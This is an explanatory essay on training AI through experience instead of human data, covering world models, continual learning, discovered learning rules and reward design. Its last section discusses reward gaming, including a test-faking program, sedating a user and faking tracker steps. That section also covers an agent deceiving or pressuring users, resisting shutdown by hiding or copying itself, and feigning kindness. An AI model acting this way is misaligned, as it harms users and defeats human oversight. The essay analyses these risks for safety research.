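| L0 | An answer, a test or a judgement for every example |
| L1 | Judgements that a program can learn from and apply to new examples |
| L2 | Tasks and environments, but no longer the evaluations |
| L3 | General aims and tools, while the system produces most of its own tasks or environments |
| L4 | Overall intent and safety limits, while rewards, tasks and skills develop together |

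Absolute Zero fits best at L3. Yang and colleagues describe L4 as an ideal and warn that the parts of such a loop may adapt to one another without getting better at anything else. For example, a teacher might drift into setting puzzles about sorting longer and longer lists. The student's score on those puzzles would keep rising while its score on an independent test stayed flat. Yang and colleagues call this kind of failure curriculum collapse and say that generated tasks have to stay varied, solvable and relevant.

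In principle, Python does not limit the supply of problems the way XLand2 does, because a program can describe any computation. But a system could write any number of Python puzzles without finding out whether a drug works.

### A world bigger than the learner

Sutton doubts that any simulated environment will be enough. He and Khurram Javed, his former student and the cofounder of Oak Lab, appeal to what they call the big world hypothesis. According to Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023*, Javed presented it in a March 2023 talk, proposing that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best way to behave.

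A taxi driver is in this position. She can't memorise every parked van and burst water main in London, and what she remembers from this morning may be wrong by the evening. She has to work from a rough map in her head and keep correcting it. The hypothesis is therefore an argument for continual learning, which is learning that continues throughout a system's working life.

Sutton also uses it as an argument against simulators. By Sequoia Capital's summary, he and Javed think the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out of data is ‘a big mistake’* quotes Sutton calling any simulation of the world "microscopic" and reports him adding that nobody can produce synthetic data for other people's minds.

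*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) makes the hypothesis precise by treating the agent as part of its environment. Its example is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. Patterns in the grid can carry out any computation, so in principle someone could build an agent out of a patch of cells, and the grid around it would be bigger than the agent, whatever the agent's size.

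Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that such an agent is always limited by its capacity and does worse if it stops learning. The second conclusion depends on how they score the agent. Their measure, interactivity, is high when the agent keeps behaving in new and complex ways that it can still predict from its past experience. An agent scored only on keeping a room at 20°C might do no worse if it stopped learning.

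The Game of Life also shows that Sutton's objection combines two complaints. One is that a simulator is too small to keep a capable agent busy. This need not be true, because the rule of the Game of Life can be stated in one sentence, yet it produces a world that no agent inside it could exhaust, at least on an infinite grid. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) calls for simulators in which a larger agent can always do better and the best agent of any fixed size never stops learning.

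The other complaint, that a simulator leaves out most of the facts about our world, is much harder to answer. An agent could spend a million years in the Game of Life without learning that aspirin thins the blood.

### Silver's simulations

Silver, by contrast, plans to use simulations. In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, he says agents inside them could learn to achieve goals and work together, but he gives few details. NVIDIA, which is helping Ineffable Intelligence design its computing systems, says Ineffable's system will train on experience quite distinct from human language.

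Kahn reports that Ineffable Intelligence's head of science, Wojciech Czarnecki, worked at DeepMind on agents that learned to play capture the flag as teams in the video game Quake III Arena. The company may therefore be planning large simulated worlds with many agents, although this is only a guess.

Simulations are much faster than laboratory experiments. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. A single laboratory running hour-long experiments one after another would need about 560 years to complete that many.

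An agent trained in a simulator risks learning things that are true only there. Where researchers can't write a perfect simulator, as they can for Go, they can learn one from data. But the thesis *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a learned simulator is always approximate, and can be badly wrong about situations the data did not cover. Small errors also add up over many steps, and an agent rewarded for its results in the simulator will tend to find the errors that increase its reward.

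The thesis also tested an agent, PEARL, that had no simulator to practise in. It had to take over a building's heating and ventilation with no earlier data, and cut carbon emissions while keeping the temperature between 19°C and 24°C. It spent the first three hours trying the settings whose effects it could predict with the least certainty. Over a year in a mixed-use building in Athens, it produced 31% less carbon dioxide than a standard controller that follows simple rules. But in an office in Athens and a seminar centre in Denmark, the standard controller produced slightly less than PEARL.

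These buildings were simulations. Comparing five controllers three times each in three real buildings would have taken 45 years' worth of heating. Letting agents learn directly from the world is often impractical, even for researchers who want to do it.

### Comparing the environments

Some newer environments fall between hand-made simulators and the real world. In a learned video world, a neural network generates each frame in response to the user's actions. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turned a written description into a scene that a user could explore for a few minutes. Odyssey's *Our Path to Superintelligence* describes a later system, Agora-1, that lets several people or AI agents share one generated world.

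Other developers simulate societies. In 2023, researchers at Stanford created Smallville, a simulated town where a language model controlled each of the 25 inhabitants. One of its creators, Joon Sung Park, explains in Sequoia Capital's *Simulating Humans at Scale* that the project relied on the human behaviour that language models learn from their training data. His company, Simile, now simulates human behaviour and societies commercially.

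| Environment | What decides the outcome | Speed | Scale reached | What it can't teach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checkers and running code | Logic, or what the program actually does | Usually seconds or less | About 100 million proofs generated by AlphaProof; a checked proof of 17 million lines | How the physical world behaves |
| Games | Rules that people wrote | Much faster than human play | 29 million games in AlphaGo Zero's longest run | Anything outside the rules |
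| Generated game worlds | A physics program and generated rules | Faster than real time | 25 billion possible tasks in XLand2 | Anything its designers did not allow to vary |
| Learned video worlds | A network's prediction of the next frame | About real time | Minutes of explorable video; worlds shared by several agents | Facts missing from the recordings |
| Societies of agents | How the other agents behave | Depends on the agents | Almost 900 players in AlphaStar's league | How real people would behave, where the agents differ from them |
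| Robots and laboratories | The physical world | Minutes to years per trial | Far fewer trials than in simulation | Anything that takes millions of slow trials |

Proof checkers and running code are the only environments in the table that are both fast and completely reliable about their subject, which helps explain why developers use them so much. Outsiders are now building them too. In Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, Johannes Hagemann describes a hub where Prime Intellect's users can share environments, and the secure places the company provides to run code.

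Odyssey claims that learned worlds would remove the limit that fixed games place on an agent's intelligence. Learned worlds could well offer more variety than XLand2, because recordings contain far more than designers could list. But variety doesn't make a world accurate. If an agent drops a new alloy into acid, a video model will show a plausible result, whether or not it is the real one. Odyssey has also explored whether agents can help to improve the worlds they train in. Unless someone keeps checking those worlds against reality, an agent and its world could end up with the same errors.

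Societies of agents have a similar problem. Agents built on language models behave somewhat like people, but only as far as human text and later training have taught them to. Agents that learn from scratch, such as the capture-the-flag teams, may learn to cooperate, but they will not learn what makes a human customer angry. Sutton's remark about other people's minds applies to both kinds of agent.

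Physical experiments avoid this problem, but they are slow and expensive. ARIA's Albert worked only with simulated instruments, partly because connecting it to real ones would have been difficult. A sensible developer would probably combine environments, letting a system practise in simulation and saving real experiments for questions on which the simulator can't be trusted. The system could then use the results to correct the simulator.

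### Does the learner need a body?

A system that has to learn from the physical world may seem to need a body. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists think intelligence depends on having one, because they believe words mean nothing to a creature that has never touched or moved anything. Zahavy's argument about Einstein's bodily sense of falling belongs to this tradition.

Ma and Narayanan think intelligence requires grounding but not embodiment. They define grounding as the process that gives symbols meaning by tying them consistently to things outside the symbols, and embodiment as having a place in physical space. The word "balance" is grounded for a program that can check a bank account, spend money and see the number fall, even if the program has no body.

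They then define intelligence as four abilities and ask what each requires:

- Motivation requires grounding, because symbols alone don't make one situation better than another.
- Prediction does not even require grounding, since language models predict text very well from its statistics.
- Understanding causes requires an environment that responds consistently to the agent's actions.
- Learning from experience requires the same, plus some way to tell good outcomes from bad ones.

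They conclude that intelligence does not need a body, since a digital environment can meet all of these requirements. Their example is a language model that has to earn a certain amount of money online within a fixed time. It can write and sell software, see which products bring in the most, and change its plans. A person handles tasks such as identity checks but may not contribute ideas.

The argument depends heavily on how intelligence is defined. Someone who thinks intelligence includes knowing how to catch a ball will reject the list of abilities, and Ma and Narayanan accept that other definitions could lead to other conclusions. They respond to the worry about physical intuition by saying that intelligence doesn't require it. That may be true of intelligence in general, but a superintelligence has to excel at nearly all intellectual work, including engineering and chemistry, so it would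 need to know a lot about how matter behaves.

A system without a body could get this knowledge from instruments, as scientists do. Astronomers study stars they have never touched, and chemists use a machine to measure the mass of a molecule. If the system could order experiments and read the measurements, it would be in contact with the physical world.

Ma and Narayanan concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in systems with bodies, because a good simulated world is so hard to build. But the most capable general systems in late 2026 are language models that developed without bodies, and some of them, such as GPT-6 Astra, are becoming competent at controlling robots. This makes it unlikely that a system must begin with a body, though experience of one may still add something.

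### How much of the human perspective remains?

An environment can exclude human data and ratings and still contain many human beliefs. Suppose the people in Silver's flat-earth society build a simulator instead of a language model. They give its world a flat surface and an edge because they think the real world has them. An agent that has never read their writing sails off the edge and concludes from its own experience that the Earth is flat.

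Silver's thought experiment therefore also counts against simulations, because a simulator built from a mistaken belief can't correct that belief. Silver could reply that a simulation only has to teach an agent how to explore, plan and cooperate, and that the agent can learn the facts later in the real world. That is a reasonable hope, since people also learn general skills from games. But the agent would then need real-world experience as well as practice in the simulation.

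Some simulators are less misleading than the one in the flat-earth society. A simulator's designers may know the basic laws without knowing their consequences, just as the people who wrote the rules of Go did not know the best moves. An agent in an accurate simulation of fluids could discover a wing shape that no engineer had considered, though it could not discover that the simulation's equations were wrong.

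Learned video worlds take in human choices in another way, through what people choose to film. People mostly film what interests them, from where they happen to be standing, so there is far more footage of weddings than of the inside of a working jet engine. But a video world can also be learned without human recordings. Google's GameNGen, a neural network that simulates a video game, learned from recordings of a reinforcement learning agent playing the game, although people had still designed the game itself.

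Proof checkers also contain human decisions, because people choose the axioms and the formal language. People can't choose which theorems follow from the axioms, so a checker can confirm a result that every mathematician expected to be false. But a checker alone doesn't distinguish important theorems from trivial ones. Absolute Zero's teacher has the same limitation, since its reward measures a puzzle's difficulty, not whether the answer is worth knowing.

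Laboratories go furthest in separating results from human beliefs, because a thermometer's reading doesn't depend on what anyone expected. People still design the instruments and decide what to measure, however, and a laboratory with only a thermometer will never detect radioactivity.

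## What would the learner itself need?

An environment can only reward what a learner tries, so the learner has to explore. Silver and Sutton think human data allowed researchers to neglect exploration. A language model trained on human text can already produce roughly sensible answers, so it needs to explore less, and human raters judge its progress for it. A system that learned chiefly from experience would have to explore and judge its progress for itself. It would also have to predict the results of its actions and keep learning for as long as it ran.

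### Exploration

In the earlier problem with 20 steps and ten options at each, a learner that picks at random succeeds about once in 10²⁰ attempts. If training on human data lets it pick the right option half the time at each step, it succeeds about once in a million (2²⁰). At a million attempts per second, the first success takes about a second with that training and about three million years without it.

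This is the best argument for starting from human data, and it doesn't require the data to be especially good, because reinforcement learning can start from habits that are wrong half the time.

But such habits also steer a learner away from strange solutions. If a solution needs one step that the learner takes only once in a million times, its chance of success falls to about one in 500 billion. Letting the learner ignore its habits and pick at random on a tenth of its steps partly remedies this. It then succeeds about once in 260 million attempts, a 2,000-fold improvement, and on problems with no strange step it still succeeds about once in six million. The remedy fails when a solution needs several strange steps. With five, the chance of success is about one in 10¹⁵. AlphaStar had this problem with aircraft, because building them is useless without also learning to fly them.

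Researchers have better methods of exploring than acting at random. An optimistic learner treats an untried action as good until it learns otherwise, much as AlphaGo Zero's search favours moves it has seldom visited. A curious learner earns extra reward for reaching situations it failed to predict, but it may get stuck watching random static, which is always unpredictable. Silver and Sutton call for practical ways of exploring the real world that find behaviour "radically different from human priors", so they evidently think the existing methods aren't good enough.

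Rewards along the way help far more. With a reward after every five correct steps, even the random learner would need only about 100,000 attempts for each stage, or 400,000 in all, provided it remembered the earlier stages. But someone has to decide where to put those rewards, and anyone who can do that already knows roughly how to solve the problem.

Researchers often test exploration in the video game Minecraft. The player starts with nothing in a randomly generated world and has to gather wood, make tools and dig for iron before mining a diamond. This takes experienced players about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), OpenAI's researchers got around the exploration problem by copying people. They trained a model on online videos of people playing, then improved it with reinforcement learning until it could make a diamond pickaxe. They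 needed only about $2,000 worth of recordings from paid players to work out which keys the people in the videos were pressing.

### Learning what a situation is worth

Temporal-difference learning, Sutton's answer to rare rewards, keeps an estimate V of how much future reward to expect from each situation s. It updates the estimate after every action:

```
V(s)  :=  V(s) + a · [ r + g · V(s′) − V(s) ]
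```

Here r is the reward for the action, s′ is the new situation, g is the discount on later rewards, and a is the step size, which controls how fast the estimate changes. The part in brackets measures how much better or worse the result was than the learner's estimate.

Suppose an agent in Minecraft has some wood and values its situation at 4. It makes a pickaxe, earns a reward of 1, and reaches a situation it values at 10. With g at 0.9 and a at 0.1, the part in brackets is 1 + 9 − 4 = 6, so the value of having wood rises from 4 to 4.6. The next time the agent gets wood from a tree, this increase will slightly raise the value of standing near a tree.

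The agent learned this without finishing the game. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to finish an answer and get a mark before it could learn anything, which would be impractical for a system that pursues a goal over several years. *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* calls it bootstrapping when a learner uses one estimate to improve another. Bootstrapping can also spread mistakes, because a learner that overrates one situation also overrates whatever leads to it.

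### Practising inside a learned model

Where AlphaGo Zero used the rules of Go to look ahead, MuZero learned a substitute for them, with a network that does three jobs:

1. It turns what the program observes into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers.
2. Given a hidden state and a possible move, it predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
3. For any hidden state, it suggests promising moves and estimates the value.

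MuZero then searches through hidden states much as AlphaGo Zero searched through board positions. It is trained to predict values, rewards and good moves accurately, but its hidden states don't have to contain enough information to reconstruct the board. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this kind of training objective value-aware. MuZero played Go, chess and shogi at least as well as AlphaZero and also learned dozens of Atari games. Its predictor is one kind of world model, but *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) warns that researchers also use the term for video generators and several other things.

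Dreamer 3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, presented, uses its world model for practice instead of looking ahead before each move. The model learns from real play to predict observations and rewards. It then generates imagined sequences of 16 steps, and the agent learns from them which situations are valuable and which actions lead there. The learning target R for each imagined step is:

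```
R(now)  =  r + g · [ (1 − λ) · V(next) + λ · R(next) ]
```

When λ (lambda) is 0, this target is the same as the one in the value-learning formula. When λ is 1, the agent adds up the imagined rewards and uses V only at the end of the sequence. The example code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* sets λ to 0.95, so a success at the end of a sequence can affect the values at its beginning in a single update.

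Dreamer 3 learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings, and beat MuZero on Atari with a fraction of the computation. It also found diamonds in Minecraft with no human data, in all ten training runs. This was a success for learning from scratch, but people had made the exploration easier. The agent earned rewards for items on the way to the diamond and could craft tools with simple commands. Hafner and colleagues also made blocks break faster, because an agent that acts partly at random would almost never hold a button down for hundreds of steps.

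The rewards along the way mattered because Dreamer 3 sets g at 0.997, which halves a reward's value for every 230 steps of delay, or about 12 seconds of play. A diamond 20 minutes away would count for less than 10⁻³¹ of its full value.

Dreamer 3 and MuZero also differ in what their models are trained to predict. Performance fell more when Hafner and colleagues stopped Dreamer 3's model from learning to reconstruct its observations than when they stopped it from learning to predict rewards and values. This makes sense when rewards are rare, because every step still provides an observation to learn from. The drawback is that the model also learns to reconstruct details that don't matter, such as the pattern on a wall.

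In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) went back to human data and trained Dreamer 4 without any practice in the real game. The model learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. The agent first imitated the players, then improved through reinforcement learning inside the model, with a penalty for moving too far from what it had imitated. In 1,000 one-hour tests in the real game, it made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found a diamond 0.7% of the time. An agent that started from Google's vision-language model Gemma 3 and only imitated people made the iron pickaxe 11% of the time.

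| Agent | Human data | Practice in the real game | Controls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | About 270,000 hours of online video | Yes | Mouse and keyboard | Diamond pickaxe |
| Dreamer 3 | None | 100 million steps | Simplified | Diamonds in all ten training runs |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours of recorded play | None | Mouse and keyboard | Diamonds in 0.7% of tests |

Dreamer 4 also offers evidence of how much a system can learn by watching. When the researchers kept the record of players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, the model's predictions of what actions would do scored 85% as high as with the full record on one measure of picture accuracy, and just as high on another. In another test, the model had recorded actions for Minecraft's ordinary landscape but only video of the game's two other worlds, one of them full of lava. It still predicted fairly well what actions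 would do there. So a system may need only a little data about actions to learn from a great deal of video, at least in a game with consistent rules.

Errors still accumulate, as in any learned simulator. If each predicted step has a 99% chance of being right, a 16-step sequence has an 85% chance of containing no errors, but a 1,000-step sequence almost always contains at least one. People who played inside Dreamer 4's model could complete 14 of 16 short tasks, such as building a wall, compared with five in the best earlier model that the researchers tested. But the model uses only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

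Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics*, reduce the errors that accumulate by splitting planning between models. One model proposes nearby situations the agent could reach, and another works out the actions to get there. On simulated navigation and object-handling tasks, this improved performance by 135% over planning with a single model.

Language models can also simulate environments. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Ding, 2026) describes models that predict how software and other digital environments will respond to an agent. Agents that practised in these simulations improved more than agents that trained only in the real environments. However, the simulator had learned from more than ten million records of agents using real environments, so this method gets more out of real experience but still depends on it.

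### Does every capable agent have a world model?

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of long-term goals must have learned a model of the world, whether or not anyone built one into it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued that "the world is its own best model", which suggests that an agent could perhaps do without a model and just learn good reactions. Rafiee and Sutton quote him with approval.

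The theorem is about an agent that can pursue any goal made up of as many as n subgoals in a row. For every such goal, its chance of success has to be at least 1 − δ (delta) times that of the best possible agent. Let P be the true probability that an action has a particular result. From the agent's choices alone, an observer can then estimate P with an error of at most:

```
error  ≤  √( 2 · P · (1 − P) / ((n − 1) · (1 − δ)) )
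```

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.75 for an agent that can manage only two subgoals, and that limit is too loose to be useful. The limit falls to 0.075 with 101 subgoals and below 0.01 with 10,001.

The proof works by offering the agent a series of choices. Suppose a lamp's switch works 70% of the time. An observer asks a robot to press it 100 times and achieve one of two goals, lighting the lamp more than 60 times or lighting it 60 times or fewer. A competent robot goes for more than 60. If the observer keeps raising the number, the robot will change its choice at about 70. The observer can therefore tell how reliable the switch is without looking inside the robot.

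"Contain" therefore has a weak meaning here. The robot's choices carry the information in a world model, but its network might not store that information in any recognisable form or use it to plan. The model can also be badly wrong about rare events. Richens and colleagues show that an agent whose goal depends only on the immediate result of its next action can choose perfectly without a model.

Their proof assumes a finite world that the agent can observe completely and whose rules never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't see everything, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to recover a model.

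The theorem applies however the agent learned, so it doesn't support either side of the dispute over human data. If a language model can reliably achieve long chains of goals in some environment, its choices contain a model of that environment, whether it learned by reading or by practice.

### Learning that doesn't stop

If the world is far bigger than any learner, as Sutton believes, learning has to continue after a system's release. Developers can't simply keep training a language model, because ordinary networks gradually lose the ability to learn, as Sutton and his colleagues showed in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare et al., 2024).

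They used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to create a long series of equally difficult tasks. In each task, they trained a network to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, using 1,200 pictures, and tested it on 200 new ones. They then trained the same network on another pair. It scored up to 88% on early tasks, but by the 2,000th it did little or no better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers.

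The loss was worse in reinforcement learning. A simulated robot ant learned to walk with PPO, a standard algorithm that developers have also used to train language models on human ratings. The ant improved for about three million time steps and then got worse. After 20 million, it failed every time, even though its environment had not changed.

Dohare and colleagues found that many of the network's units, the simple parts that pass signals to one another, had become almost permanently inactive, while others had become too similar. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a small amount of replacement to ordinary training:

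1. For each unit, the program keeps a running average of how strongly its output affects the next layer.
2. Every so often, it picks the unit with the least effect, leaving out units that are still new.
3. It gives that unit fresh random incoming connections, so that the unit can learn something different.
4. It sets the outgoing connections to zero, so that the change doesn't disrupt what the network has already learned.

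In one experiment, continual backpropagation replaced about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates. The network learned to recognise 100 kinds of object, starting with five and adding five at a time. By the end, an ordinary network was five percentage points less accurate than one trained from scratch on all 100. Continual backpropagation removed this loss, and it also kept the ant walking.

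Besides resetting units, a simple penalty on large connection weights also helped. It let a network keep improving for at least 5,000 of the two-object tasks, although it worked less well for the ant. These networks were tiny by current standards. In a separate test on handwritten digits, bigger networks lost less of their ability to learn, so the problem may be milder in a large language model, but Dohare and colleagues could not afford to test one.

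Losing the ability to learn is also different from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton says forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The 2024 experiments don't establish this. The researchers kept training the network on old kinds of object when they added new ones, so that forgetting would not affect the results.

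### Sutton's OaK design

Sutton's plan for combining these methods is called OaK, short for Options and Knowledge. An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as "walk towards the door until you reach it". Knowledge is what the agent learns about the results of following its options. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) lists five steps, which a household robot could carry out like this:

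1. Construct a feature. From its raw observations, the robot forms the feature "the kettle is full".
2. Pose a subtask. It sets itself the problem of making that feature true.
3. Learn an option. By trial and error, it finds a way of filling the kettle and learns when to stop.
4. Learn a model of the option. It learns to predict how long filling the kettle takes and what the kitchen will be like afterwards.
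5. Plan with the model. It can now treat "fill the kettle" as a single step in a plan for making tea.

The robot can then build new features from the old ones and repeat the steps. The reward for making tea might come from a person, but nobody has to tell the robot that filling kettles is a useful skill.

If this worked, it would solve much of the exploration problem without human data. Suppose four options, each five steps long, cover the 20 correct steps, and the agent has ten options to choose from each time. Picking options at random would succeed about once in 10,000 attempts instead of once in 10²⁰. The agent would also plan four steps ahead instead of 20, so errors would have fewer steps over which to accumulate.

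Every part of OaK keeps learning. Each connection in its networks has its own step size, which the agent adjusts by testing what improves its predictions. The robot could then revise its predictions quickly about where someone left the mugs but slowly about whether water flows downhill.

In a lecture that The Tech (2026) reported, Sutton compared the subtasks to play. People decide to learn football or a foreign language, and "in no way are all possible sub-problems built in." He still needs a reliable way for networks to learn new things without forgetting old ones, and a method for making new features out of existing ones. The lack of the second is serious because making features is the first of the five steps. A robot could invent endless features, such as "the kettle's shadow touches the third tile", and spend all its time learning useless skills. OaK is supposed to rank features by how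 useful they turn out to be, but the robot may have to learn a skill before it can tell whether the skill was worth learning.

Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, the programmer John Carmack's AI company, to build such agents at Oak Lab in Toronto, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. In The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Sutton calls current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and says they need fundamentally new ideas. The lab wants to build a system with a trillion parameters that learns continually and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. The single A100 chip that trained Dreamer 3 can draw 400 watts, and Dreamer 3's largest version had 400 million parameters. Oak Lab's system would be 2,500 times larger and use a twentieth of the power, which will probably require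 new hardware as well as new algorithms.

### Learning rules that nobody wrote

People worked out the value-learning formula by hand, along with most of the other methods these systems use. The bitter lesson suggests that a program should eventually find better ones. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, an earlier attempt at this, treated it as an open question whether a program could find alternatives to ideas as basic as value functions.

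A DeepMind team that included Silver (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) developed a larger system called DiscoRL. It replaces the hand-written formula with a neural network, the meta-network, which determines how an agent changes after each experience. The meta-network starts with random settings, so the updates it produces are useless at first. A large population of agents learns from these updates, each in its own environment, and the system measures how well they perform. It then adjusts the meta-network in the direction that would have improved their performance, and repeats the process.

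The agents also make extra predictions that have no assigned meaning, and the meta-network determines what they predict. Some came to predict large rewards in the near future, as a value estimate would. Others predicted how varied the agent's choices were about to become, which the usual formulas don't track.

The researchers trained one version of the rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. They then used it, unchanged, to train new agents in two collections of games it had not been trained on. They trained a second version, Disco103, on all three collections and tested both versions on three more unfamiliar games, including the dungeon game NetHack. The discovered rules beat or came close to the best human-designed rules. They improved as the researchers added more environments, and they worked for agents much larger than the ones used to discover them.

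This is good evidence that people don't have to design the learning rule. But they still designed the process that searched for it, chose the games, and decided that a higher score meant a better agent. Every environment was a game in which the effects of a decision usually show up within minutes. A rule that suits such games might be poor at learning from a drug trial that lasts five years.

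## What would it be rewarded for, and what would it want?

DiscoRL trained agents on games that each came with a score. Good health and a good education have no score, so anyone who wants a system to pursue them has to choose a reward to represent them. That choice influences what the finished system tries to achieve, though not always in the way its designers intended.

### A reward with two levels

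Silver and Sutton point out that many quantities in the world can be measured, such as exam results, profits and energy use. A developer could reward an agent for any one of them, but a general assistant has to serve whatever goal its user names. They therefore sketch a reward function that is a neural network, which takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and outputs a single number. That number might be based on heart rate, sleep and steps if the user wants to get fitter, or on exam results if the user wants to learn Spanish.

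The agent learns from this number at the lower level. At the upper level, the user reports how satisfied they are, and those reports adjust the network. A very simple version for fitness would be:

```
reward  =  a × (steps ÷ 1,000)  +  b × (hours of sleep)  −  c × (resting heart rate ÷ 10)
```

Suppose a, b and c all start at 1, and the user's resting heart rate is 60. A plan with a run at dawn gives 14,000 steps and five hours of sleep, for a reward of 13. A gentler plan gives 8,000 steps and eight hours of sleep, for a reward of 10, so the agent recommends the dawn runs. After two weeks the user reports being exhausted, and the upper level raises b to 3. The rewards are now 23 and 26, so the agent switches to the gentler plan.

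The attraction is that one complaint changes how the agent uses thousands of later measurements. The complaint also isn't prejudgement, because the user had tried the plan. But neither level measures health itself, and an agent that can order goods and hire people has other ways of raising the numbers:

| Signal | What the user had in mind | Another way to improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Walking more | Strap the tracker to a paint shaker |
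| Hours of sleep | Better rest | Sedate the user |
| Resting heart rate | A fitter heart | Slip the user a drug that slows the heart |
| Spanish exam results | Learning Spanish | Bribe the examiner |
| Reported satisfaction | A happier user | Pressure the user into good reports |

Most of these tricks come from *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) by Steven Byrnes, who researches how to give such agents safe goals. With b at 3, strapping the tracker to a paint shaker to record 100,000 steps while the user sleeps for eight hours earns 118, compared with 26 for the gentler plan. The user would presumably complain, and the upper level could respond by setting a to zero. The gentler plan would then earn 18, but 16 hours of drugged sleep would earn 42.

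### Is reward enough?

Silver and Sutton expect crude signals like these to produce a very capable system partly because of a hypothesis they published earlier with Singh and Precup. *Reward is enough* (2021) proposed that intelligence and the abilities that go with it can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. For example, a squirrel that only has to avoid hunger still needs to remember where it buried its nuts, and it needs enough social intelligence to bluff about where they are so that other animals don't steal them.

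Critics disagree about what is wrong with this claim. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls it almost meaninglessly vague, because its only support is that existing abilities are consistent with it. Almost any ability can be described, after the fact, as a way of getting reward. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, argues that reward maximisation fails to explain knowledge, language and imitation, and compares the hypothesis to radical behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour through rewards and punishments. AlphaStar's poor results without human games suggest that a reward can define success without giving a learner any realistic way to achieve it, which is a more practical problem.

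Other critics doubt that a single number can express every goal. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) notes that the hypothesis refers to a single-number reward, which its proponents think can represent trade-offs between several objectives. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the conditions that preferences must meet for a single number to represent them. These conditions rule out goals that can't be compared or traded off against each other, as *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. Suppose a user thinks that no amount of extra sleep could justify any risk of being drugged. A designer might give an hour of sleep a reward of 1 and drugging a penalty of 1,000. The agent would still accept a 1-in-2,000 risk of drugging the user for one more hour of sleep. A bigger penalty would lower the risk it accepts, but no finite penalty would bring that risk to zero.

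*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks also can't be captured by a reward that depends only on the present situation. Suppose a robot has to lay a matching knife and fork, either both silver or both steel. If it earns a fixed amount for each piece, the two matching pairs together earn as much as the two mismatched pairs together, so the matching pairs can't both earn more than the mismatched ones. A reward that takes account of the earlier choice solves this. Silver and Sutton's network can compute such a reward because it takes in the agent's past interactions, but it still outputs a single number.

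None of these objections shows that reward can't produce a superintelligence. The squirrel example is more worrying for safety, because deception is one of the abilities the squirrel develops in pursuit of food.

### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that the most powerful future systems will be reinforcement learning agents, but disagrees that their proposal would make such agents safe.

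In specification gaming, an agent earns reward for behaviour its designers didn't want. In a boat-racing game, an agent scored more points by spinning in circles than by following the course. A program rewarded for passing tests can replace the tests with code that always reports success, so even automatic checks need protection. A more capable agent would have more ways to do this. Byrnes thinks the best way to maximise a fitness reward might be to force the user to exercise endlessly and stop them from switching the agent off.

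Adding the user's approval to the reward gives the agent a reason to control that approval. It could threaten the user, deceive them, or alter them so that they show fewer signs of distress. The upper level doesn't help much if it can only choose between rewards that an agent can game. Byrnes compares a reward with 100 adjustable weights to a "100-dimensional snake pit". In the fitness example, removing one trick made another trick the best option.

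An agent might learn the wrong goal even from a perfect reward. Such agents plan with learned estimates of value, like those in temporal-difference learning. Training brings the estimates close to the reward in situations the agent has experienced, but they can differ from it when the agent considers something new. This is called goal misgeneralisation. Byrnes's example is a person who refuses an addictive drug to avoid becoming addicted, even though taking it would be highly rewarding. An alcoholic may even take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which changes their future rewards. This is admirable in a person, but it means designers can't assume an agent will leave its reward function unchanged.

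Developers currently deal with such problems by trial and error. They run an agent, notice something wrong, switch it off, change the reward and try again. Byrnes expects this to work well for some time and then fail suddenly, once agents can plan around the correction, as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed brings a packed lunch. The agent with the paint shaker earns 118 a day and can expect at most 42 after a complaint, so keeping the user from complaining is worth at least 76 a day. A capable agent might hide what it was doing or copy itself to another computer. Nobody could then switch it off, so it would be too late to learn from the mistake.

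Byrnes thinks that without new techniques, a powerful agent that learned from experience would almost certainly be pretending if it seemed kind. Most people have innate social drives that make them care about others, and he thinks language models inherit some of this from human text. The agent would have neither those drives nor that text. If it watched someone queue for ice cream, it would learn that queuing is a way to get ice cream, but not that pushing in is wrong.

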